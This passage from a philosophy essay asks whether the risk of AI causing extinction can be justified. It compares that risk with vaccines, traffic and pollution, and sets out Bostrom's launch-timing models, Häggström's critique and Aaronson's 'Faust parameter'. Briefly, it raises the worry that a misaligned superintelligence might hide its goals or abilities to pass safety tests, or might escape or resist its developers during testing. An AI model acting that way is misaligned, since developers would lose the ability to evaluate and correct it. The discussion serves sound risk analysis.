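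The ex ante view has also attracted interest in public health. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose observed that slightly reducing a small risk for a whole population often saves more lives than greatly reducing a large risk for a few people. John's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* gives minimum alcohol prices and routine statins as examples of policies that may do very little for any one person. John's *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (2014) describes the conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He argues that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many such cases, but he doubts that it can fit them all and concludes that it is only part of an ethics of risk.

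Curran gives an example in which a precaution saves a life but is in nobody's interest beforehand. One person in a group of a million is going to die of a disease, and nobody knows who. A pill would prevent the death but make everyone in the group feel sick. If the nausea is worse than a one-in-a-million chance of death, everyone has reason to refuse the pill. Ex ante contractualists must therefore oppose some precautions against small risks, presumably including some safety rules for cars and factories. Their case for precaution about AI depends on the risk to each person being larger.

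### The four activities compared

Suppose an activity gives someone a probability *p* of death, that they would otherwise live *L* more years, and that they value what they get from the activity as much as *b* years of life. Their ex ante complaint against it is

*pL* − *b*

A person who gains on balance from an activity has no complaint against allowing it. People who would lose from a ban have complaints against banning it. On the strictest version of contractualism, the activity is permissible only if the strongest complaint against banning it is at least as strong as the strongest complaint against allowing it.

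Someone with 40 years left loses about 21 minutes of expected life from a one-in-a-million chance of death, nearly five months from a 1% chance and four years from a 10% chance. Whether a loss is trivial depends on what other people stand to lose. The philosopher Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator, writing for Rethink Priorities, give an example that suggests roughly how much smaller than another person's a loss must be to count as trivial. Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. You can remove either Amy's risk or the risk to the 200. Helping the 200 would prevent two expected deaths and helping Amy would prevent half of one, but Fischer and his collaborator think Amy's claim probably outweighs all the others combined, because each of them is so small compared with hers.

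Her risk is 50 times theirs. The table uses this ratio as a purely illustrative cut-off to show how much one other person would have to gain before each complaint became trivial.

| Activity | One person's risk of death | Expected loss of life | Trivial beside a benefit to someone else worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One US factory at the usual limit, most exposed neighbour | 1 in 10,000 over a lifetime | 35 hours | 73 days |
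| Yellow fever vaccine, one dose | 1 in 700,000 | 30 minutes | 25 hours |
| Higher speed limit, 100 hours a year on rural US interstates | 1 in 31,000 a year | 11 hours a year | 23 days a year |
| AI, 0.0001% chance of extinction | 1 in 1,000,000 | 21 minutes | 18 hours |
| AI, 1% | 1 in 100 | nearly 5 months | 20 years |
| AI, 10% | 1 in 10 | 4 years | 200 years |

The factory's figure is too high, because doctors can cure some cancers and most cancers occur late in life. A worker who would lose their job if the factory closed has a stronger complaint than the neighbour, so the factory may operate. But if a filter would remove the risk and cost each customer only a few pence, the neighbour's complaint is stronger than any customer's, and the factory should install it.

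Someone who lives where yellow fever is common gains much more from the vaccine than they lose by spending 30 minutes getting it, so they have no complaint. A traveller who will never go near the disease would have a complaint if anyone insisted on vaccinating them.

If Ashenfelter and Greenstone's figures are right, someone who drives 100 hours a year on rural interstates saves about four hours of travel time under the higher speed limit but loses about 11 hours of expected life. The average driver then has a small complaint against the higher limit, so ex ante reasoning does not justify every risk that a society has become used to.

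An AI system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction is about as easy to justify as a dose of vaccine. Many users would gain far more from it than the equivalent of 21 minutes of life, and the complaint of someone who never used it would be trivial compared with their gain. At 1%, the system would have to be worth nearly five months of life to a person to leave them better off, and a better search engine or office assistant probably wouldn't be worth that much. Others could call the complaint trivial only if one of them stood to gain about 20 years. At 10%, the complaint is never trivial, because one person would have to gain about 200 years, which is impossible in an ordinary human life.

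On this view, a 1% risk could still be permissible if the benefits were large enough. With the values in Frick's case, a child should accept up to a 20% chance of death to avoid a paralysed leg. But without the risky vaccine, each child in that case is certain to be paralysed or die, whereas most people who go without a new AI model keep the life they already have.

Developers can also often delay a system's release rather than cancel it. Suppose that two more years of safety research would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.5%. Waiting would give someone with 40 years left about 73 more days of expected life, and would be worthwhile for anyone who valued those days more than two years' use of the system. This probably includes most healthy people, but perhaps not someone with a fatal illness who might die during the delay.

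### Häggström's taxi and the acceptable chance of extinction

The taxi driver in Häggström's example wants to jump an opening bridge, with a 1% risk of killing everyone on board. The jump would save five minutes, but a passenger with 40 years left to live would lose nearly five months of expected life. If only time counted, the jump would be worthwhile if the chance of death were below about one in 4 million.

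Writing in August 2025, before GPT-5's release, Häggström compares the driver's proposal with OpenAI's decision whether to release the model. He describes three differences: nobody can reliably estimate the probability that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe, the possible benefits and losses are both vastly greater with AI, and the driver at least asks the passengers. Häggström thinks these differences oblige OpenAI to show even more restraint than the driver.

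On the ex ante view, the greater stakes are not clearly a reason for restraint. Each person's complaint is the same whether four people or 8 billion share the danger, and a widely useful product may do much more for each person than save five minutes. Häggström's point about the stakes depends on counting lives, which ex ante contractualists do not do.

Häggström also considers how small a chance of extinction would have to be for people to accept it. He would not object to a traffic manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash, because he takes far greater risks whenever he crosses a street. He thinks crossing a street also has a greater than 10⁻³⁰ chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. Some probabilities of extinction must therefore be small enough to ignore. At one in a million, he gives serious weight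 to the 8,000 expected deaths but does not call the risk forbidden on that ground alone, because decision theorists disagree about whether to multiply very small probabilities by very large losses. Ex ante contractualists largely avoid this difficulty because they compare one person's expected loss of 21 minutes of life with another person's benefits and never multiply by 8 billion.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development their "Faust parameter". He puts his own at 2%, arguing that AI might save humanity from the many other dangers it faces. An ex ante contractualist could accept this argument if AI raised each living person's overall chance of survival, but that is a demanding condition. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the largest human-made extinction risk apart from AI is about one in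 30 over the next century. If so, AI would have to remove about 60% of that risk to make up for adding a 2% risk of its own. It would have to remove even more to benefit the many people alive today who will not live through the century.

Häggström puts the present danger well above 10% and says his own limit is far below that, though he gives no figure for it. He accepts that others may dispute his estimate of the danger, but argues that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model.

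His precedent is the first nuclear test. Three physicists on the Manhattan Project examined whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They found it very unlikely but still called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead in July 1945. The people in charge did not know, as physicists do now, that the atmosphere could not have ignited. On the ex ante view, their decision has to be justifiable on the evidence they had, so the harmless outcome does not vindicate them.

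### AI and a lifetime of traffic and pollution

One objection is that the table compares AI with unusually small parts of other activities. Over a lifetime, traffic kills about 1% of people worldwide and air pollution about 13%. If people may impose these risks on one another, it is hard to see why a 1% risk from AI should be ruled out.

The objection is right that we should compare whole practices with each other. Otherwise anyone could make a danger look trivial by dividing it into small enough parts. The excess pollution from Volkswagen's cars shortened the average American's life by about one minute, and repairing the cars would have prevented the loss of perhaps two minutes more. Each owner would have spent far longer than that taking the car to a garage. Each American's complaint about the pollution, judged alone, therefore seems too weak to justify the repairs, even though the repairs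 would have prevented about 130 deaths. Contractualists can avoid this result by considering a rule that allowed every manufacturer to cheat, which would expose each person to a much larger risk.

Traffic as a whole is justifiable because its benefits are very large. Without it, most people would lose access to jobs, affordable food and ambulances, and even someone who seldom travels would probably lose more than five months of life. A 1% risk from the whole development of AI could be justifiable in the same way if AI brought comparable benefits. The precautionary view is therefore much weaker at 1% than the comparison with a single factory suggests. At 10%, AI would be about ten times as dangerous to the average person as a lifetime of traffic, and its benefits would have to be correspondingly larger.

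But a useful practice can include many unjustifiable risks. Drunk driving is wrong even though traffic as a whole is worth having. If people would accept a 1% risk from the whole development of AI, and this development involved 35 major releases, an equal share for each release would be about one in 3,500. A company that accepted a 2% risk from one model would be taking twice the risk people had accepted for the entire industry.

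Air pollution is much harder to justify than traffic. If each death takes 15 years of life on average (a guess, since most of the dead are old), a 13% lifetime risk shortens the average person's life by about two years. That is more than the expected loss from a 1% risk of extinction from AI and less than the loss from a 10% risk. For some people, the benefits of the polluting fuels may be worth two years. But a child in a smoky home has a strong complaint if the family could have had a cleaner stove at modest cost, and so does someone who lives downwind of a power station and gets little of its electricity. On the ex ante view, much of today's pollution is unjust, so the fact that societies tolerate it does not support the case for AI.

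### Claims to help and complaints about harm

In their post for Rethink Priorities, Fischer and his collaborator use ex ante contractualism to argue that contractualists should support the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which provides bed nets, rather than efforts to reduce the risk of extinction.

Fischer and his collaborator begin with a case from Scanlon. Jones, a technician, is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of the World Cup final for ten minutes. No number of disappointed viewers could justify leaving him there. Amy's case extends this reasoning from certain harms to chances of harm. They then argue that bed nets meaningfully reduce some people's risk of death, while work to prevent extinction reduces everyone's risk only slightly. They cite a common assumption that such work might lower the risk by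 one in 10,000.

Lowering a person's risk of death by 0.01% would be worth about 35 hours of life to someone with 40 years left. Commenting on the forum copy of the Rethink Priorities post, one reader supposed that a net might lower an unusually vulnerable person's risk by 0.3%, which is 30 times as much. People who do not yet exist have even weaker claims, because any particular possible person is very unlikely ever to be born.

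Fischer and his collaborator concede that work on AI would be the better choice if extinction were likely enough and the work reduced the risk by enough, but they doubt that most people should believe these conditions are met. Fischer told readers his point was that anyone who gives contractualism some weight probably shouldn't devote all their resources to preventing extinction. He was not trying to show that contractualism is true.

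Curran describes a case in which the same reasoning seems to go wrong. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a city. A government can either protect the city or pay to cure one man, Donald, who will otherwise die. Protecting the city would prevent 5,000 expected deaths, but each resident's claim is much weaker than Donald's. Curran thinks a government should be free to protect the city, and suggests that it could justify a programme of disaster protection, because over many places and years the programme would almost certainly save lives. This is an ex post justification, since it is based on who will end up alive. Curran doubts that it extends to dangers such as rogue AI, because each effort to prevent them makes so little difference. But Curran is mainly discussing the very distant future, and a government that can stop a dangerous AI system this year has far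 more control over the outcome.

Fischer's argument is about what help people can demand, and it has much less force against complaints about someone who creates the danger. A taxi passenger has only a weak claim to a stranger's donation for safer bridges but a strong complaint against a driver who wants to jump one. A donor might reduce each person's risk by one in 10,000, while a developer whose system has a 1% chance of killing everyone imposes a risk 100 times as large. Donating to AI safety also leaves less money for bed nets, whereas a developer can hold back a dangerous system without taking nets from anyone, so the competing complaints come mainly from people who would have used the system or profited from it.

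If a rival would soon release an equally dangerous system anyway, one company's restraint may reduce each person's risk only slightly, which seems to weaken the complaint against that company. But contractualists assess principles as well as single acts. A principle that allowed every company to proceed whenever its rivals would could leave each person facing the full 1% risk, and anyone could object to it for that reason.

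Amy's case raises a more serious problem. Suppose an AI system with a 1% chance of killing everyone would also give one incurably ill patient a 50% chance of recovery. If Amy's claim outweighs those of the 200, the patient's claim should outweigh everyone's complaint about the AI system. The same would be true of a chemical that offered the patient the same chance but gave each person an independent 1% chance of death. One patient's chance of recovery would then justify about 80 million deaths, which hardly anyone would accept.

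Contractualists could reply that endangering people is harder to justify than failing to save them, so the patient has no claim to a cure that puts everyone else at risk. Fischer and his collaborator make a similar distinction when they discuss Jones. But the strength of a complaint would then depend on more than expected gains and losses, which are all that matter in the argument about Ann.

Alternatively, they could let small risks of death to different people add up to some extent. Francis argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to a large number of people, which the most popular ex ante and ex post views deny. Eight billion complaints about a 1% risk might then outweigh one patient's claim. But the many small complaints about traffic and factory emissions would add up too, so some risks that seemed trivial for each person might no longer be acceptable.

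## The view that AI resembles risks people accept for their own benefit

People can reasonably accept a large risk in return for a large enough benefit. Some think the benefit of advanced AI is easily large enough, because it might add far more years to people's lives than it puts at risk. A simpler argument is that people endanger one another every day and therefore can't object to AI merely because it might kill someone.

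### Driving, flu and AI

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker makes the simpler argument in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues against deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. A deontologist might say that nobody may build advanced AI because nobody may put other people's lives at risk. Decker points out that everyone already does. A driver may run somebody over on the way to work, and someone who stops to chat may pass on flu. If these acts are permissible, building AI can't be wrong just because it might kill people. The deontologist could answer that AI is far more dangerous than a drive to work. But Decker thinks anyone who starts arguing over which numbers to believe has "acceded to consequentialism", the view that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong.

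Decker is right that a rule against every act that might kill someone would forbid almost everything. But people can use numbers without being consequentialists. Suppose a factory would expose one neighbour to a 1% chance of death and save each of 10 million customers £1. If the value of a statistical life is £2 million, the risk costs £20,000 and the savings come to £10 million, so anyone who adds up costs and benefits would let the factory open. Someone who thinks nobody may impose more than a one-in-10,000 risk of death on another person would forbid it, however many customers it had. Both use numbers, but only the first adds different people's harms and benefits together.

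Decker could ask why the limit should be one in 10,000 rather than one in 1,000. Any sensible answer will involve what people gain and lose under each limit, so consequences matter. Most deontologists accept this, but think other things matter too. The exact limit may be somewhat arbitrary, as a speed limit is, but the risk of killing somebody by driving to work is far below a 1% risk from AI. At US death rates, a person would have to drive about 900,000 miles to create a 1% chance of killing somebody.

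Decker also thinks extinction is nothing special, because everyone will die anyway and extinction only makes those deaths happen at the same time. He accepts that some safety work is worthwhile. But if he had to choose between stopping AI entirely and developing it at a substantial risk of extinction, he would develop it, because he thinks AI offers the only plausible way to escape death.

The fact that a victim would have died eventually does not excuse murder. Death is bad for people largely because of the life they lose, and extinction this year would take about 40 years of life from the average person. Decker thinks that being dead doesn't matter to the dead, but then it is hard to see why escaping death would be worth a substantial risk. To make his case, he needs some estimate of how much life people could gain and lose.

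### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom has tried to calculate whether the possible benefits of superintelligence justify the risk. He imagines a patient with severe heart disease who can expect to live only a few more months. The patient's risk of death is small on any one day, but it accumulates. A bypass operation carries a much larger immediate risk, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many healthy years. Bostrom thinks humanity is in a similar position because about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. Russian roulette is different because a player who refuses to pull the trigger is safe.

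His simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30, so he assumes that people have 40 years left on average. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If medicine could keep everybody at that rate permanently, people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

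(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 shows that 1 − *x* must be more than about 0.03, so *x* can be as high as about 97%.

The answer depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's life, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, which holds only if *x* is below about 33%. Bostrom also allows for life getting better. If each year after the launch were worth two ordinary years, the limit in the 20-year case would rise to about 67%.

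In the model, superintelligence is certain to deliver these longer lives if it doesn't kill everyone. Suppose it has only a 10% chance of doing so, and otherwise leaves people with their ordinary 40 years. Survivors of the launch could then expect 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years on average, and the highest risk worth taking would be 77%. Even if the chance of success were 1%, a 25% risk of immediate death would be worth taking. Few people would take that bet, which suggests that most value a very distant year of life less than next year.

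Bostrom considers temporal discounting, which gives less weight to benefits the later they come. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 present years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to 44%. If superintelligence also has only a 10% chance of delivering the longer lives, the limit is about 7%.

The other reason is risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once, although their average remaining life would be the same if they refused. Bostrom represents this with a curve from health economics on which the value of a life rises with its length raised to the power 0.74. Someone with 40 years left would then accept an even chance of death only if surviving meant living for at least 102 more years. Risk aversion makes much less difference than discounting,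 lowering the 97% limit to 93% and the 33% limit to 26%.

Doctors would hardly call either figure an ordinary surgical risk, since a real bypass operation kills roughly 2% of patients. Bostrom's argument depends mostly on the size of the benefit.

### Waiting for a safer launch

Developers might put off launching superintelligence until it was safer, just as a patient might put off an operation until a more skilful surgeon was available. In his next model, Bostrom weighs the fall in risk against the deaths that occur in the meantime. He assumes that everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying in each year before the launch, which gives an average remaining life of 40 years, and that research reduces the danger by a fixed proportion each year.

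Suppose the risk is now 20% and a year of research would cut it by a tenth, to 18%. Waiting a year gains two percentage points of safety. But it also means a 2.5% chance of dying before a launch that would have had an 80% chance of success, which is a loss of two points. At a risk of about 20%, therefore, it makes little difference whether people wait. At higher risks they should wait, and at lower ones they should launch. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that the exact dividing line is

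(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful one, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. The table shows how long people should wait under this formula.

| Risk if launched now | Research cuts risk by 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
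| 5% | launch now | launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2 years |
| Dividing line | 69% | 19% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

The longest waits are justified when safety research progresses at a moderate pace or when the initial risk is extreme. If progress is very slow, waiting rarely reduces the risk enough to justify the deaths it causes, and if progress is very fast, the risk is soon low enough to stop waiting.

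If AI were merely useful, a healthy person would have good reason to wait two years while researchers cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.5%. In Bostrom's model the same wait is a mistake, because it adds a 5% chance of dying before the launch to avoid a 0.5% chance of dying from it. The case for launching sooner therefore depends almost entirely on whether superintelligence would stop people from dying.

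Discounting lengthens the best delay because it reduces the value of future centuries. With a 50% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate extends the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. Risk aversion also favours waiting somewhat longer. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, an impatient person may prefer to launch sooner.

Bostrom doubts that safety research will progress at a constant rate. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they can study superintelligence itself, he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then a gradual slowdown. He therefore argues that developers should be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should build the system quickly and then pause before deploying it widely, often for some months or a few years.

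In this model the catastrophe can happen only at launch, so researchers can study a finished superintelligence without danger. That seems optimistic, because a system might escape or resist its developers during testing. The leading developer might also be unable to pause for long. Bostrom himself says leads in the industry amount to a few months.

Bostrom also models safety tests. Decision-makers start out thinking that the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, which average 50%. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. Passing one test would lower the average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%, even before any further safety work. But the tests hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because systems with those risks pass 90% and 80% of the time. The best plan is then to launch early if the results are good and delay if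 they are bad. Bostrom notes that testing helps only if decision-makers act on the results. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, warns that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, might hide its goals or abilities. A very dangerous system could then pass.

Even without such complications, Bostrom's arithmetic does not always favour speed. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks there is a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Not every disaster would be an extinction, but if we put 50% into the table, people should wait about two to nine years unless safety research is making almost no progress. Christiano wants developers to pause improvements to their algorithms until their security and safety methods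 are ready. In an interview with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he gives no current approach more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence.

### Old and young, sick and healthy

An 80-year-old loses much more by waiting than a 20-year-old. If superintelligence would add 20 years to anyone's life and the only choice is to launch it now or never, a person with ten years left should accept up to a 67% risk of death, while someone with 60 years left should accept only up to 25%. The next table compares how long different people should wait for a safer launch, using the formula for the dividing line and assuming that research cuts the risk by 10% a year.

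| Person | Chance of dying within a year | Should wait while the risk from AI is above |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old in a rich country | 0.07% | 0% |
| Average person alive today | 0.8% | 6% |
| Average person in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 19% |
| 80-year-old in the US | about 5% | 32% |
| Patient with an even chance of surviving the year | 50% | 87% |

Healthy 20-year-olds already have the death rate that Bostrom expects a successful AI launch to bring. Unless the launch would also make life much better, they gain nothing from hurrying it and should wait while the danger keeps falling, at least until they are older. People who are poor or miserable have more reason to hurry than comfortable people of the same age, since they have less to lose and more to gain.

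The table also shows a weakness in the model. A constant 2.5% annual risk of death gives the right average lifespan, but it implies that one person in 40 dies every year. The 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites amount to about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people are at low risk now and at much higher risk later. His model therefore overstates the deaths during a short delay by a factor of about three. With realistic death rates, an initial risk from AI of 20% that fell by 10% a year would justify waiting for about ten years rather than eight months.

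Many people think public policy should give extra weight to those who are worst off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick are badly off and can't wait. He rejects the opposing idea that anyone who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years, which would mean that the young have the most to lose and developers should wait considerably longer. He suggests that extra years appeal less to old people mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. These patients evidently valued their lives, but the researchers did not ask whether they would endanger their grandchildren to live longer.

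### How far the launch resembles a vaccination

Vaccination resembles Bostrom's surgery more closely than air pollution or traffic does, because people accept a small risk from the vaccine to avoid a larger one from the disease. Superintelligence might avert a larger danger than any vaccine does, since measles kills only a small share of the people who catch it, while ageing eventually kills nearly everyone who survives everything else. Someone who is otherwise certain to die can sensibly accept a much greater risk than someone who probably won't catch measles. But ageing kills most people late in life, whereas a childhood vaccine can give someone another 70 years or more of life.

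Doctors can also choose whom to vaccinate, as they do with yellow fever, but nobody could launch superintelligence only for the dying. A 20-year-old would have to take the same risk on the same day as a patient with a few months to live, even though the best launch date for the patient may be decades too early for the 20-year-old.

The evidence of benefit is much stronger for vaccines. Researchers test them on volunteers before general use and then follow millions of recipients, whereas nobody has yet reversed ageing in a human. AI's recent achievements make a medical breakthrough more plausible. In November 2026, Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in a form that a computer can check. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that no AI result checked this way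 had yet needed to be retracted. But doctors would have to test a treatment for ageing on people and watch them for years. Bostrom himself expects clinical trials to slow any medical benefit from AI that falls just short of superintelligence. If trials also slowed the benefits of superintelligence, many of the people developers had hurried to help would die before they could be treated.

A society can sometimes switch to a safer version, as the US did when it switched to the injected polio vaccine. But that vaccine already existed, whereas nobody yet knows how to build a safe superintelligence. If researchers could find treatments for ageing without superintelligence, people might get the same benefit more safely and could wait much longer to build it. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might be worth spending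 50 years on safety research, because fewer lives would be lost in that time than in ten years at current death rates.

Another worry is that a pause might never end. In the forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that rapid progress depends on a surge of investment, which would be hard to restart after a pause. AI would then advance only through gradual improvements in computer chips. Bostrom also worries that a temporary ban could become permanent. Suppose a pause would halve a 20% risk of extinction. With 1,400 years at stake, and ignoring deaths during the pause, the pause would still lower life expectancy if it had more than about an 11% chance of lasting forever. With only 20 extra years at stake, the pause would be worthwhile unless that chance was above about 43%.

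Bostrom says a pause could also backfire by pushing development into less careful countries or secret military programmes, or by letting computing power pile up and cause a sudden jump in ability once the pause ended. He finds a short pause by a leading developer relatively attractive, because it ends when rivals catch up, and he sees more danger in government bans. For such reasons, he says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

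### What people would actually choose

Bostrom also limits his models to the interests of people alive today, leaving future generations for later work. He measures those interests mainly by how long and how good people's lives are. In these models, a parent who would give up centuries of life so that humanity could continue is making a mistake.

Häggström thinks this leaves out most of what people want. He doubts that an average person would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, and thinks they would more likely find the offer absurd. One could reply that people are confused about their own interests and that developers may go ahead for people's benefit, but Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects taking a 95% risk of killing everyone to give people very long lives. He also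 faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

Decker predicts the opposite. He believes everybody now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, since they risk death every day for lesser pleasures. Neither he nor Häggström cites a survey. People's behaviour gives some support to both predictions. Seriously ill patients accept dangerous operations, but very few people pay to have their bodies frozen in the hope that future doctors will revive them, which is about the closest existing equivalent to Bostrom's bargain.

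Bostrom has answered critics who raised similar objections online. He agrees that his calculations leave out some of people's preferences. People who want their children to live happily have a reason to favour a later launch, but he points out that many also want their parents to survive, which is a reason to favour an earlier one. In the paper he suggests that the two reasons roughly cancel out. That is doubtful, because many old people would presumably refuse extra decades of life if this put their grandchildren in even slight danger. The argument also leaves out grandchildren who are not yet born.

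Bostrom also defends the narrow focus as one part of a larger view. A person who is unsure which moral theory is right might give each plausible theory some influence over the decision, like seats in a parliament, and it then helps to know what each theory implies. He also argues that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. They spend much less on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste than on amenities for people alive now, and they leave large debts to later generations.

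This shows that governments give future people less weight, but not that they give them none. Even a little weight can make a large difference. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, as one critic proposed, they could wait longer before launching AI. In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 20% and research cuts it by 10% a year, they could wait about 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be about 6% rather than 19%. Another objection is that the formula treats a chance of killing everyone the same as the certainty of killing that fraction of people.

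### Aaronson's Faust parameter

Scott Aaronson has said he might accept a 2% risk, which is far below Bostrom's limits but well above the risks that regulators usually allow from a single factory. He originally considered accepting this risk in exchange for knowledge rather than longer life. In *Should GPT exist?*, published in February 2023 while he was working on AI safety at OpenAI, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as those questions have answers. The answers he hoped for included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the true quantum theory of gravity.

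For someone with 40 years left, a 2% chance of death reduces life expectancy by nearly ten months. A scientist who has thought about such questions for decades might accept that loss, but many people would rather have the ten months. If AI offered longer life instead, nearly everyone would have a reason to accept a 2% risk to gain two years or more, unless they could get the same gain more safely by waiting.

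Aaronson also asked whether curiosity should outweigh fear until AI did at least 0.001% of the harm that people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. That share of the world's road deaths alone is about 12 a year, and he believed that ChatGPT had killed nobody. The test is reasonable for a product that causes scattered accidents but poor for extinction, because the death toll would be zero until everyone died.

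Aaronson's example of nuclear power fits the comparison better. Campaigners in the 1970s and 1980s opposed nuclear power to protect people from radiation, but Aaronson argues that they increased the use of fossil fuels by making nuclear power slow and expensive to build. He has climate change in mind, but fossil fuels also kill people by polluting the air, so precaution about one danger can prolong another. Bostrom makes the same point with his example of a patient who refuses surgery. This does not show that the operation is safer than the disease, and opponents of nuclear power could at least study past accidents to estimate how bad the next one might be.

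Aaronson's 2% was a limit on acceptable risk, but some readers took it for an estimate of the actual risk. His reply the following month, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, also put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". He later explained in *On being wrong about AI* that the estimate covered only the classic scenario of a superintelligence pursuing some alien goal, and that he thought a catastrophe involving AI in some other way was much more likely. He joked that he got the figure by taking the geometric mean of the 50% that his most worried friends might consider sane and the 0.1% that his other friends might, which is about 2%.

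Aaronson later wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that he had been wrong about the greatest challenge facing civilisation and that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had been right. A month later, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he urged mathematicians and computer scientists to press AI companies to pace their progress and prevent a catastrophe.

By November 2026, AI had supplied a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the answers on Aaronson's list, without any catastrophe. People would keep everything AI has already discovered if developers paused, so only future benefits can justify further risk. They would also have plenty to learn during a pause, since the proof fills 17.4 million lines of computer code and Aaronson expects human mathematicians to need years to understand it.

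## The view that certain deaths are harder to justify than a chance of extinction

Traffic will almost certainly kill about a million people next year, whereas an AI system with a 5% chance of causing extinction has a 95% chance of killing nobody. On some moral theories, this difference counts in AI's favour.

The idea comes from the ex post view, on which somebody who dies on the road can complain of losing their life, however small the risk was on any one trip. But governments have to decide before they know who will suffer what, so they need a way to anticipate complaints. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, suggests that supporters of the view rank everyone from worst off to best off in each possible outcome. They don't know who the worst-off person will be, but they can often say how likely that person is to die, whoever it is. They then multiply the strength of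 a complaint against death by that probability.

Suppose an AI system has a 5% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and a chemical gives each of them an independent 5% chance of death. Each person faces the same risk in both cases, so on the ex ante view the complaints are equally strong. But the chemical will kill about 400 million people, each with a full complaint against death. With the AI system, even the worst-off person has only a 5% chance of dying, so the strongest complaint is a twentieth as strong. If complaints don't add up across people, the AI system is much easier to justify.

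### Victims nobody can name

The case for judging by outcomes starts with harm that will certainly happen to someone, though nobody knows to whom. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) describes an example from the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz Moreau. A hundred labourers are about to till a field containing one unexploded mine, which will seriously injure one of them. Only you know how to clear it, but you are weak and would catch pneumonia if you did. The injury is ten times as bad as the pneumonia. Each labourer has a 1% chance of injury, which is a tenth as bad as pneumonia, so on the ex ante view you need not clear the mine. Reibetanz Moreau thinks this is wrong because one labourer will certainly be injured, and it hardly matters that nobody knows which.

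Scanlon originally had a different reason for judging by outcomes. Suppose a government picked a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments. If the research saved enough lives, the policy could improve everyone's prospects before the selection, so ex ante contractualists seem to have to allow it. Frick replies that every step of a policy must be justifiable to each person when that step is taken. Once the government has picked its subjects, it can't tell them that the experiment is in their interest. Scanlon endorsed the ex ante view in 2013, and Frick's reply seems to answer his original objection. The reply doesn't help the labourers, because nobody learns who the victim is until the mine explodes.

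Rüger imagines a villain who holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. Zeta's box is made of ordinary glass and the other 25 are made of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether the villain shoots at Zeta, who will die, or at the other 25, whose boxes will stop the bullets but shatter and leave them permanently disfigured. If you refuse to choose, he kills everyone. On a scale from 0 for death to 10 for full health, a disfigured life is worth 9.5. All contractualists would save Zeta, because she would lose 10 points and each of the others would lose only 0.5.

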